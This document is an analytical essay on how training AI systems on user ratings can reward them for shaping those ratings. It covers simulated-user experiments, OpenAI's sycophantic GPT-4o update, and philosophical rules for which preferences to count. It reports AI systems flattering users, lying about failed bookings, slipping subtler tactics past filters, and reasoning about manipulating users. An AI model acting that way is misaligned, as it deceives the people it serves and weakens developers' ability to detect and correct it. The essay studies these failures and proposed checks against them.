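The covariance condition explains how such a small group can have this effect. It applies to each prompt separately, and the prompts contained information about the user. Suppose a harmful answer scores 1 point more than sound advice with 2% of users and 1 point less with the other 98%. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the harmful answer scores 0.96 points less on average, and training makes it rarer. If it can, training makes the harmful answer more common for the 2% and rarer for everyone else.

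The background information for susceptible users originally hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, but the researchers got similar results without these hints. Paid raters are probably safer from such targeting. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, and training can then favour only what works on raters in general.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour in conversations about personal problems, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's results on standard tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.

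The second remedy was to have another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four kinds of filter tested was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings but led to a subtler way of avoiding bad ratings. A filter removes only the methods it can detect, so training still rewards the model for pleasing susceptible users and favours whichever methods get through.

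Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. This is unsurprising, because the tests did not resemble the conversations in which the model behaved badly. Inspecting answers from the training conversations worked better when the behaviour was blatant, but not when it was subtle.

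All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They call the conversations about risky decisions unrealistic because the users enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the chatbot more highly for it. The results are therefore good evidence that training can find and exploit such users if they exist, but they don't indicate how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves.

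The simulations are also a limited test of whether a model can change its future judges. In some conversations, the model's first message influenced the rating that followed its second. But the models that played the users did not change from round to round, so they couldn't become more dependent or more tired of flattery, as real users might. Training on conversations of up to ten steps became unstable and did not increase harmful behaviour much.

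### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Ratings from real users probably contributed to the sycophancy of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update it added the users' ratings as another signal. It also incorporated memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

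An additional training signal can be useful at one weight but harmful at a slightly higher one, where it outweighs the primary signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a correction 0.6 points above an agreeing answer, while users' ratings score the agreeing answer 1 point higher. If the users' ratings count half as much as the primary signal, the correction leads by 0.1 points overall and training reduces agreement. If they count 80% as much, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2 points and training increases agreement.

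Before release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, as did its small user trial. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the user trial had gone well, and later called this "the wrong call".

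The trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. If training had made the model better at winning thumbs-up ratings, that would count as success in the trial, whether the answers had improved or become more flattering. The expert testers were a more independent check because the model had not been trained on their reactions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and user comments that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation. User feedback contributed to the problem but also helped expose it within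 days, as might happen if users tire of flattery.

In that first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* goes further and describes the company as optimising for immediate gratification over potentially harmful outcomes. That reading is plausible, but the evidence does not establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things together and reported no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the users' ratings. Meta made such a comparison when it trained its chatbot on heart emojis, so the effect of that training is easier to attribute.

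### Changes after the rollback

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block the release, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people enjoy at first and regret later. But later ratings would then count towards earlier answers, so training could reward a model for changing what satisfies its users.

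OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a training signal. This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues later analysed. On a test where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that the main model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

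These improvements are large and go beyond preventing an increase. However, if the company measured them with the same kind of score it used in training, some of the improvement may reflect a shift from forms of sycophancy that the score detects to forms that it misses.

OpenAI then worked on how its models respond to emotional dependence and distress. According to its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. The company and its advisers set those standards, so a response could fail even if the user liked it.

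Sycophancy persisted into 2026. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to examine conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage from its report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Raters can rarely check answers on these two subjects. The figures do not show that training rewarded sycophancy, because they include no comparison with an earlier stage of the model.

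OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes, including those on sycophancy, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. The old version already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update went out. A written rule affects a model only to the extent that training rewards following it.

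### Persuasion with and without a plan

Firms and party leaders usually choose to persuade, so an investigator could look for their plans in budgets, memos and speeches. The same search at an AI company might find no such plans, because training can make persuasive answers more common without anyone intending it.

Someone can also intend to persuade without gaining from it. The typical brand in the television study lost money on its advertising, though its managers presumably meant to increase demand. In the worked example, by contrast, training rewards the model for agreeing with false beliefs even though nobody wants it to.

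Markets and elections can also reward persuasion that nobody planned. The covariance formula has the same form as the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If some firms happen to use advertising that creates new wants, and these firms grow faster than their rivals, such advertising will account for a growing share of the market even if none of the firms knows why it works. But selection among firms takes years and selection among parties takes several elections, while a training run can compare millions of answers in much less time.

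A firm has to pay for its advertisements, and a party that reverses its position may lose supporters. But a model usually needs no more computation to write a misleading answer than an honest one, so even a small advantage in ratings can make misleading answers more common.

When Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it replied, what it wrote usually defended harmful advice as good for the user and often showed a willingness to manipulate her for her own benefit. This might suggest that models plan to manipulate people, but the researchers caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers. They had not trained it on written reasoning, so it had learned the harmful behaviour without any reward for writing down a plan.

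A manager who discovers that a misleading advertisement sells can decide not to run it. In training, a developer has to notice that misleading answers earn reward and change what is rewarded. OpenAI did this by rewarding GPT-5's reasoning model for admitting when it could not complete a task. In a test with broken browsing tools, the model gave deceptive responses 11% of the time, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. The two models also differed in other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement.

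## Deciding which judgments to count when the optimizer has changed them

A recommendation service shows Bob conspiracy videos until he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates the videos highly. Someone deciding what to show Bob next could count his present judgment, count his earlier one, or choose between them based on how his mind changed. The produced share would not settle the choice, because it measures how far the service moved Bob's ratings, not whether he judges better now.

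Carroll and colleagues devised the examples of Bob and of Alice and her diet assistant. They asked which of a person's changing judgments an AI system should serve, and found a serious problem with every answer they considered.

### Bob's two views

AI training normally assumes a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action. Carroll and colleagues propose a model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which each of a person's cognitive states θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action earns a score and may also move the person into a different state, which changes how they score later actions.

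Bob has two possible states. At each step the service can push conspiracy content, which gives him the altered view, or do nothing, which returns him to his original one. The scores per step are:

| | Push conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's altered view | +100 | −100 |

Suppose training adds up the scores Bob would give at each step, using whichever view he holds at the time. The first push costs 100, because Bob still has his original view, and every later push earns 100. Over H steps, a service that always pushes therefore earns

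−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100H − 200

A service that never pushes earns 10 per step, or 10H over H steps. Over two steps it earns 20, while a service that always pushes earns 0. Over three steps, always pushing earns 100 and never pushing earns 30, and the gap grows with every further step. Judged by Bob's original view, those three pushes are worth −300.

Recommendation systems that learn from clicks over long periods use roughly this method, since each click reflects what the user likes at that moment.

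Lowering the original Bob's score for the first push would only delay the result, even if −100 understates how much he hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. At −1,000, pushing would still win from 13 steps onwards. The original Bob could lower his score further for longer periods, to cancel whatever the altered Bob would gain, but the altered Bob could then raise his own scores in response. Carroll and colleagues point out that this would never end.

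The total also makes sense only if a point from Bob before the change is worth the same as a point from him afterwards. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before a change, and at 25 and 20 after it. She prefers to be left alone both before and after. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore overrides a preference she never gives up, because influencing her makes her give higher scores.

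### When the original view is the bad one

Scoring everything by Bob's original view would make the service leave him alone, but this remedy works only because he started with the view that most readers trust. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected his ratings, then under the same rule, the service would push conspiracy content forever. If he later lost interest by chance, the service would push him back, against his wishes at the time.

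Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting new ratings periodically may not fix it, since a locked-in Bob would ask for more of the same. They also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Scoring by the initial view also doesn't stop a system from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he knows it might not make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he hates it once he does. His initial view implies that the assistant should make him a poet and keep him at it however miserable he gets.

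An appendix to the paper gives a case with the same scores as Bob's but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want the nudges. Once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants them to continue, even when she is tired. Many people who side with the original Bob would side with the energised Diana, but a rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases the same way.

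I think this is the most important argument in the paper, because it means more accurate ratings would not solve the problem. Distinguishing Diana's case from Bob's requires knowing something about exercise and conspiracy theories, or about how each of them came to change.

### Eight rules for choosing a view

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules that a developer might use:

| Rule | Judgment that scores each step | What goes wrong |
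|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The view the person holds at that step | The service converts Bob if training covers more than two steps |
| Final reward | The view the person holds at the end | The service converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The view the person held at the start | A bad starting view becomes permanent, and Derek becomes a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | The views the person would have held without the system | The system can't help people improve on where they were heading, and Derek still becomes a poet |
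| Constrained real-time reward | The current view, but the system may not alter how views develop | Useful influence is off limits, and inaction is often the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The current view, counting only the next step | The system offers clickbait, because the cost comes later |
| Privileged reward | One view that the developer picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and acting on it may still lead the person away from it |
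| Unambiguous desirability | Every view the person could come to hold | The system may act only if none of these views rates the result below inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive rule. The altered Bob scores a single push at +100, while the original Bob would have scored doing nothing at only +10. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

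The last rule in the table is the researchers' own proposal, and it works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all think either one is better than staying undecided. The system may therefore encourage either career. But it is not allowed to nudge Diana, because the tired Diana objects. Under this rule, an objection from any version of a person that could come about is enough to block the system, even a version whose views only manipulation would produce.

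These counterexamples to eight rules don't prove that every rule fails. A developer could also use different rules for different subjects, with more freedom to nudge people about exercise than about politics. But then the developer has to decide which influence is acceptable in each subject, and that decision was supposed to come from people's own scores.

### Shorter and longer horizons

The optimization horizon is the number of steps over which training counts rewards. Shortening it to two steps protects Bob, because converting him doesn't increase the total reward in that time. It also prevents a system from learning any strategy that takes longer than the horizon, such as slowly building a habit.

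But some influence brings an immediate reward. Clickbait wins a click now and loses users' trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. A longer horizon makes the system count the later loss, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The same change could also reward the system for getting users addicted. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a change of view is permanent. They prove that if the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, real-time scoring always favours the change once the horizon is long enough.

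It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube picked videos one at a time, choosing each by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. That prediction included the video's effect on what the user would watch next. Researchers have shown that if a company keeps retraining such a system on new data, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system should end up with the same strategy as one trained explicitly for the long term. By the same reasoning, a company that scores each reply by whether the user is still subscribed six months later has a six-month horizon, even if its model chooses only the next reply.

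### Approval afterwards, consent beforehand

Philosophers and legal scholars faced a similar problem when they asked which "nudges" a government may use to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects judge afterwards that they are better off. This standard allows for learning, since a reader who comes to love Jane Austen, in Hayek's example, can approve of the lessons that taught her to.

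Bob is the counterexample, since he also approves of what happened to him. The test has the same weakness in practice. When Sharma and colleagues searched Claude's conversations for distorted values, they instructed the AI classifier to look for users who regretted a change and blamed the chatbot for it, for example by saying they had been "talked into" a moral position. Without clear evidence of that link, the classifier was to answer "no" or "unknown". This is a sensible guard against false positives, but it will miss anyone whose values changed so thoroughly that they never regretted it.

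Waiting before asking people for approval can allow temporary changes in their judgment to fade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people's priorities shifted towards personal concerns while they discussed a problem with a chatbot, even though it neither mentioned values nor argued for a position. The shift had faded by the next task. But in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots that steered people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgments still had an effect 14 days later. A change that lasts that long could come from learning or from manipulation, and waiting does not distinguish between them.

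The alternative is to ask people beforehand what influence they would accept. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls these wishes "preference-change preferences", and many people have them. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others wanted the AI to be impartial.

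Requiring consent beforehand would have protected Bob, but it isn't enough, because Derek wanted his assistant's encouragement and it still made him miserable. The requirement can also rule out too much, because people are poor judges of tastes they haven't acquired yet. Diana, when tired, would refuse the nudge that she later welcomes.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggested requiring approval both before and after a person's judgment is changed. This rules out what happened to Bob and to Derek, though it still forbids nudging Diana. It also allows a lie that nobody discovers. Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to recommend running shoes, and it invents a safety test that one brand has passed. She approves beforehand because she wants a recommendation, and afterward because she likes the shoes, but she would object if she knew the assistant had persuaded her with a made-up test.

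### Reasons and experience

One way to decide which judgments to count is to look at how they changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preferences that change because someone learns or reasons from those that change through drift or personal transformation. Learning leaves a person's preferences better informed, but drift doesn't make them more informed or rational in any sense, so the new ones have no better claim to count than the old. Sunstein holds a related view, that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice.

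A test of this kind catches the invented safety test. It also has a large advantage over both kinds of approval, because it doesn't rely on the changed person to judge the change. But reasons can mislead too, and conspiracy videos are full of them. The most persuasive chatbots in the British political experiments made many factual claims, and a good number were wrong. A campaign could also mislead people using only true facts, by leaving out all those that support the other side.

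Experience is no safer a guide to which judgments to count, since a first cigarette teaches someone what smoking is like but also makes him want a second. Some good changes also involve hardly any reasoning. Children learn to share through practice long before they could follow an argument for fairness, and people grow fond of a town by living in it.

So a decision-maker has to ask more specific questions about the process: whether the claims were true, whether the person could hear the other side, and whether she could have walked away. The answers won't always support the same conclusion, but an investigator can often check them without knowing whether the final preference is a good one.

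### Sour grapes

Asking people beforehand assumes that their earlier judgment was free of the optimizer's influence. Jon Elster gave a reason to doubt this in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. By his own judgment he loses nothing by going without them, but he judges them sour only because he can't have them. Elster calls a preference formed this way an adaptive preference.

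Elster is troubled that the fox's desires adjust to what he can get "behind his back", whereas a Buddhist who trains herself to want less has chosen to change. If everyone's preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction would not help us choose between policies.

An optimizer can benefit from changed judgments without persuading anyone. Suppose a bus company cancels its evening services, and residents gradually lose interest in going out at night. A year later, a survey finds few complaints. If the company then consults residents before cutting the late-afternoon buses too, the first cut will already have changed the people it asks. It could learn more by restoring the evening buses in a few districts. If people start using them again, the lack of complaints was a poor reason to leave the buses cancelled. If they don't, they may have found something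 better to do, or they may just have lost the habit.

### Disch's defence of political leadership

The political theorist Lisa Disch thinks it is a mistake to look for preferences that politics has not influenced. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) describes a "dilemma of democratic competence", in which researchers expect representatives to respond to what citizens want, but find that what citizens want depends on the context. Disch argues that the fault lies in the researchers' expectations rather than in the citizens.

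She rejects the assumption that citizens "form and fix their preferences prior to engaging with political institutions", as she puts it in her later book (quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?*, 2022). In her view, it is proper for representatives to help bring groups together and shape what those groups want.

Suppose workers in a dozen factories have trouble breathing, and each thinks it is his own bad luck. A union connects their illness to dust and campaigns for ventilation. Nobody wanted a ventilation law before the campaign, so a survey of their earlier preferences would be useless, but it would be unfair to call the demand manufactured. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), an interviewer asked Disch where leadership turns into manipulation. She began with a similar picture, saying that people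 usually think of leaders as helping those who have a problem but may not be able to name it or find its solution.

Disch judges representation by its "reflexivity", roughly how well the political system as a whole invites and answers challenges to what leaders say on people's behalf. This is also a test of process, but it applies to the whole contest rather than to a single speech. It would explain why a prime minister's speech that opponents can attack the next morning is less worrying than a state legislator's letter that nobody answers. A private conversation with a chatbot does badly on this test because no opponent knows what the chatbot has said.

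Loyal supporters are a problem for her view, because they may hear every objection and ignore it. And if representatives created all of their constituents' preferences, there would be no independent standard to hold them to. The factory workers' case suggests a limit to this influence, since they had dust in their lungs before the union arrived. Leaders can shape what people demand, but they don't create all the facts people can use to judge the result.

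Disch's argument is about authority more than evidence. A government may be bound by a vote that its leaders helped to shape, because citizens have a right to decide. That doesn't make the vote good evidence that the policy will work. A hired rater's rating has no such authority and is valuable only as evidence, so shaping does it more damage.

### An advertisement, a speech and a reply

People's present judgment usually has to determine what to give them now, whatever shaped that judgment. It is a much worse guide to whether the influence on it was good. Three cases from earlier sections show how the tests can give different results.

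Many couples surely treasured their diamond rings, so Ayer's campaign does well on later approval. It would probably have done badly on consent beforehand, when most people thought diamonds extravagant. It fails the test of process because it appealed to a tradition that didn't exist. The campaign then created that tradition, so a woman who followed it decades later was right that other people would expect a ring. A jeweller deciding how many rings to stock should count all present demand, but a government that hears the diamond industry cite its sales as proof of a deep human need should subtract the demand the campaign created.

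The Danish prime minister's speech is harder to judge. His party's voters strongly supported abolishing early retirement afterwards, but the published averages don't show whether they approved of how they came to support it. Some voters may have been content beforehand to follow a party they trusted on a complicated subject. Others may have chosen the party partly because it had promised to keep the scheme. The process looks better if the speech taught them something about the public finances than if they followed out of loyalty. Opponents could answer him in public, and voters could leave him at the next election, which is a reason to accept their votes as a mandate. The figure from before he spoke is a better measure of how popular the policy was without his leadership.

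Suppose the chatbot tells a user that she behaved reasonably in a quarrel with her sister. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate such replies highly, so the reply passes the test of later approval, at least in the short term. Whether she would have agreed to it beforehand depends on whether she wanted sympathy or an honest opinion. The process behind the reply was poor, because the chatbot had instructions to take her side and would have done so whatever the facts. The company can count her rating as evidence that she enjoyed the reply, but not that the advice was good or that her sister was wrong.

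### Proposals from 2026

Some recent proposals accept that AI systems will change what people want and try to set limits on how. The most detailed comes from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They want a system to improve people's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the system may not cause much conflict among a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values.
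- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences may move only so far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system may not add to the factual errors on which the person's preferences depend.
- **Empowerment:** when the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep her options open.

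For bounded influence, let d(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline. The constraint is

sum of d(t) over all steps ≤ B, and d(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is a total budget for influence and δ is a limit at each step.

The constraints work better together than alone. Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because the altered Bob would endorse his conversion. But if his conversion counts as a distance of 1 at each step, three steps as a conspiracy theorist add up to 3, so a budget of 2 would stop the service. Epistemic integrity would also stop it if the videos were false.

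Alice, whose assistant soothed her into eating badly, is a harder case. Her cravings no longer conflict with her values, so her inner coherence has improved. She endorses the result, and the assistant may never have told her anything false. If her options stay open, only the influence budget still protects her, and Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave its size for others to set.

The budget has its own problems. It counts a lesson the same as a manipulation, so a patient who learns that her medicine is dangerous might use it up in a minute. The formula also compares expected preferences. If a system is equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite views, the pushes cancel out in the average and d(t) can be zero, even though the person is certain to change. The same cancellation hid the effect of the two bottled-water brands. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed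 of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so a system could move someone all the way to the limit in a single step.

They acknowledge that comparing a person with how she would have developed without the system makes sense for preventing manipulation, but not if she was heading towards addiction or violence. For education, they suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one. They also propose stricter requirements for systems with more influence. This is sensible whatever one thinks of the formulas, since a tool that someone uses once a month has little need for an influence budget.

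*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that models should learn what each user wants, within safety limits that apply to everyone. It concedes that this could lock in people's values or help a model manipulate them, but considers the risks manageable. It favours continuous learning from users' behaviour and ratings, and says the main difficulty is telling stable preferences from noise. But a changed preference can be stable too, as the altered Bob's taste for conspiracy videos is. Training on live feedback can also teach a model to single out the users who are easiest to mislead, and a personalised model has more information for finding them.

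A more radical proposal is to stop treating satisfied preferences as the goal. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns that AI systems may become very good at satisfying wants they helped create. Ruan would instead value a system by how much it adds to people's lasting capacity to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Health, relationships and control over one's own life would all count, so Bob's enthusiasm for his videos would not be enough to justify them.

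This is a version of the rule that privileges one view, and somebody still has to decide what flourishing consists of. Ruan says a legitimate procedure must settle such questions before anyone tries to calculate the answer. If that procedure relies on votes or surveys, parties and AI systems can shape those too.

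## Choosing checks on an optimizer that shapes its judges

Much of the shaping described so far worked by changing what people believed. Their own experience, a rival's objections, a test or a regulator can correct a false belief without anyone settling what people ought to want. For example, a buyer can discover that a new television lacks the resolution a chatbot promised. Changed wants are harder to deal with, and the remedies for them are mostly still ideas that researchers have tried in simulations.

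### Learning from experience

Joseph Schumpeter thought that even a picture of the prettiest girl who ever lived could not keep up the sales of a bad cigarette for long. The advertisement may sell the first packet, but a smoker who dislikes it can easily switch brands the next week. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* he accepted that producers' campaigns may have helped to create people's desire for shoes, but he still called it a genuine want, because long experience of buying and wearing shoes removes much of the irrationality that first surrounded it. Voters can seldom learn about policies this way. A country cannot try out a war at its leisure and at moderate cost, and even afterwards people disagree about what the policy caused.

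Schumpeter's footnote about bridge is more useful than his cigarette example because it explains when people learn from experience. He wrote that people think more clearly at a bridge table than in a political argument because the task is definite, the rules discipline them, and success and failure are clear. Every mistake also shows immediately and counts against the player who made it. Some political decisions meet these conditions, but some purchases don't. Residents can see by nightfall whether the council has mended the street lamps, but someone who buys a bad pension may not find out for thirty years, when it is too late to try another.

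Cigarettes fail the test too, because experience corrects only the faults that people can trace to their source. A smoker can detect a stale taste in a minute, but lung cancer, the more serious fault, takes decades to develop, and no smoker can tell from his own case what caused it. Researchers had to compare large numbers of smokers and non-smokers to establish the link. Schumpeter himself gave a similar example from hygiene. Until the end of the eighteenth century, doctors did next to nothing to keep people with measles or smallpox away from others, although the evidence had been in front of them for generations.

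Some AI outputs resemble the cigarette. If a chatbot suggests a spreadsheet formula that produces an error message, the user notices at once, knows what to blame and can try another chatbot. Advice about leaving a job or making up with a sister is more like a policy, because the user acts on it once, waits for months and never learns how the other choice would have turned out. Programs can be of either kind. Users notice immediately if a program crashes on opening, but one that exposes customers' data under rare conditions may look excellent for years.

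Another problem in AI training is that hired raters don't live with the answers they approve. A smoker who dislikes a cigarette can decide not to buy another packet, but a rater who approves a wrong answer about tax never receives the letter from the tax office. An ordinary user might receive it, but usually long after giving any thumbs-up. Her experience can improve the model only if the developer asks her again later.

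### Rivals with a reason to disagree

Schumpeter concluded that because voters are suggestible, the people do not rule in a democracy. In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* (2016), the political scientist Sean Ingham accepts this description of voters for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion.

Ingham compares the public to an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank. The banker would adopt whatever policy the autocrat wanted, so the autocrat controls monetary policy even if he has no view on it. If an adviser then gives him a view by misleading him about unemployment, he still controls the policy, because the banker would act differently if he wanted something different. This control is why the adviser misleads him and not somebody else. In the same way, voters can control policy even if politicians have influenced what they want.

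Ingham admits that this control may do them little good. He imagines a man who knows nothing about finance and has a self-serving adviser. The man decides what to invest in, but the adviser's bad suggestions take away his control over when he can retire. Similarly, someone who uses a persuasive chatbot decides what to do with its advice but may not get the result she wanted.

Ingham also accepts that enough influence would defeat popular rule. If the adviser could make the autocrat want any policy at all, the adviser would be the real ruler. Ingham calls this dominating control, and he argues that the people rule as long as they control policy and no group has dominating control over their opinions.

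Evidence that voters follow party cues doesn't show that parties have such control. Supporters may treat their party's position as a sign of which policies fit their values, and stop relying on it if the party abuses it. Ingham cites a survey experiment by John Bullock, in which more Republicans supported expanding Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, after reading a fictitious claim that their party did. But if a conservative party called for a massive expansion of welfare, Ingham thinks many of its supporters would stop treating it as a reliable guide to conservative policy. Parties may still be able to shift a long way before that happens, since the Danish parties that reversed their positions still moved their voters.

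Even if parties dominated their own supporters, they might pull the public in opposite directions, so that no party controlled the public as a whole. A policy that all the main parties support is more worrying. Ingham replies that if such a policy has no independent support, one of those parties should be able to win votes by opposing it, and if none of them does, a new party should be able to. He offers this as a plausible conjecture, and it depends on new parties being able to enter.

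AI developers meet part of this condition because no company has dominating control over its users' opinions. Users can consult another chatbot, a friend or a book. But the argument also requires a rival who gains by disagreeing. Two parties in an election want voters to reach opposite conclusions, whereas two developers both want the user to like the reply, whatever it says. If a user blames her sister for a quarrel, either company can please her by having its chatbot agree.

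Flattery seems common across the market, based on Cheng and colleagues' tests of 11 models. We would expect this if users rewarded every developer for it, but the models may also have picked up similar habits from similar training text.

Shared faults make a second opinion much less valuable. Suppose two chatbots each wrongly take the user's side in 30% of the quarrels where she is to blame. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would take her side in only 9% of these quarrels, and asking the second would expose most of the first one's errors. If the same details of her story mislead both, they could both take her side in the same 30%. She would then learn nothing from the second chatbot but would probably feel more certain.

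Competition should work better against faults that users can see, such as the obvious flattery of GPT-4o's April 2025 update. Competition has the same strength and weakness in markets, where Hayek's rival producers stop one another from controlling the buyer but all gain when she buys something.

### Tests, proofs and better-equipped raters

Persuasion has no effect on some checks. A program either passes a test or fails it, and a proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A developer can reward these results without asking anyone whether the answer looks right.

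A weak test can be as bad as a gullible rater, as Wen and colleagues found when they used only the two simplest tests to decide which programs to reward. Formal proofs still need some human review, because the computer can check that a statement follows from the assumptions but not that it is the statement the mathematician meant. Some questions, such as whether someone should apologise to her sister, have no test.

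Buyers and voters can use the same kind of check for part of what they decide. A laboratory can measure a car's fuel consumption without relying on drivers' opinions, which advertising may have shaped. An independent budget office can estimate whether a tax cut would cost what a party claims, but it can't determine whether the cut would be worth the money.

If no test exists, a developer can make the raters harder to mislead by giving them more time, access to sources, or help from a specialist. Giving Wen and colleagues' readers fifteen minutes instead of three would have required five times as many hours of work, but a developer doesn't need to do this for every answer. Suppose quick raters have approved 7,500 answers, and careful raters recheck a random 300 and find 60 wrong. The developer then knows that about 20% of the approvals were mistakes, give or take four or five percentage points.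 At fifteen minutes per answer, rechecking the sample takes 75 hours, compared with 1,875 hours for all 7,500.

Repeating the exercise after each round of training would show whether the quick raters' judgment is getting worse. If approval and the share of mistaken approvals both rise from one round to the next, part of the apparent improvement comes from the model shaping the raters' judgment. The careful raters have to stay out of the training, because once their verdicts are part of the reward, the model can learn what persuades them too.

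Another AI model can help raters by searching an answer for errors. This costs little money, but the helper is a useful check only if it catches errors the raters miss. A helper trained on the same raters' approvals may fail to flag the invented statistics that convince them. A developer can test for this by planting known errors in some answers and counting how many the helper finds.

Human feedback still plays a central role in 2026, as Sharma and colleagues noted, though it is no longer developers' only training signal. There seem to be no public figures for how much a leading model's training depends on each kind of signal. A reasonable guess is that human ratings matter least in programming and mathematics, where tests are easy to run, and most for personal advice, tone and politics, where raters are easiest to sway.

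### Ratings after the consequences

Someone who rates shopping advice at the end of the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the model can influence that prediction. Suppose a television is worth +1 to a customer if it has the feature she needs and −1 if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance that it has the feature is p, she expects a value of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

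If the true chance is 10%, the purchase has an expected value of −0.8. If a chatbot's false assurance raises her estimate to 90%, she expects +0.8 and rates the advice highly, although the television is the same. Training the chatbot on her rating then makes false assurances more common.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to prevent this by revealing the outcome before asking for the rating. Waiting for real outcomes takes time, and it would be wrong to let people suffer serious harm just to train a chatbot, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. A language model played a customer, talked to the chatbot and decided whether to buy. After learning whether the product met its requirement, it judged which of two conversations had served it better. The researchers trained another version of the chatbot on judgments made before the outcome was known.

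They then tested both versions on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about products whose features were hidden. Participants rated the chatbot immediately after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

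| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

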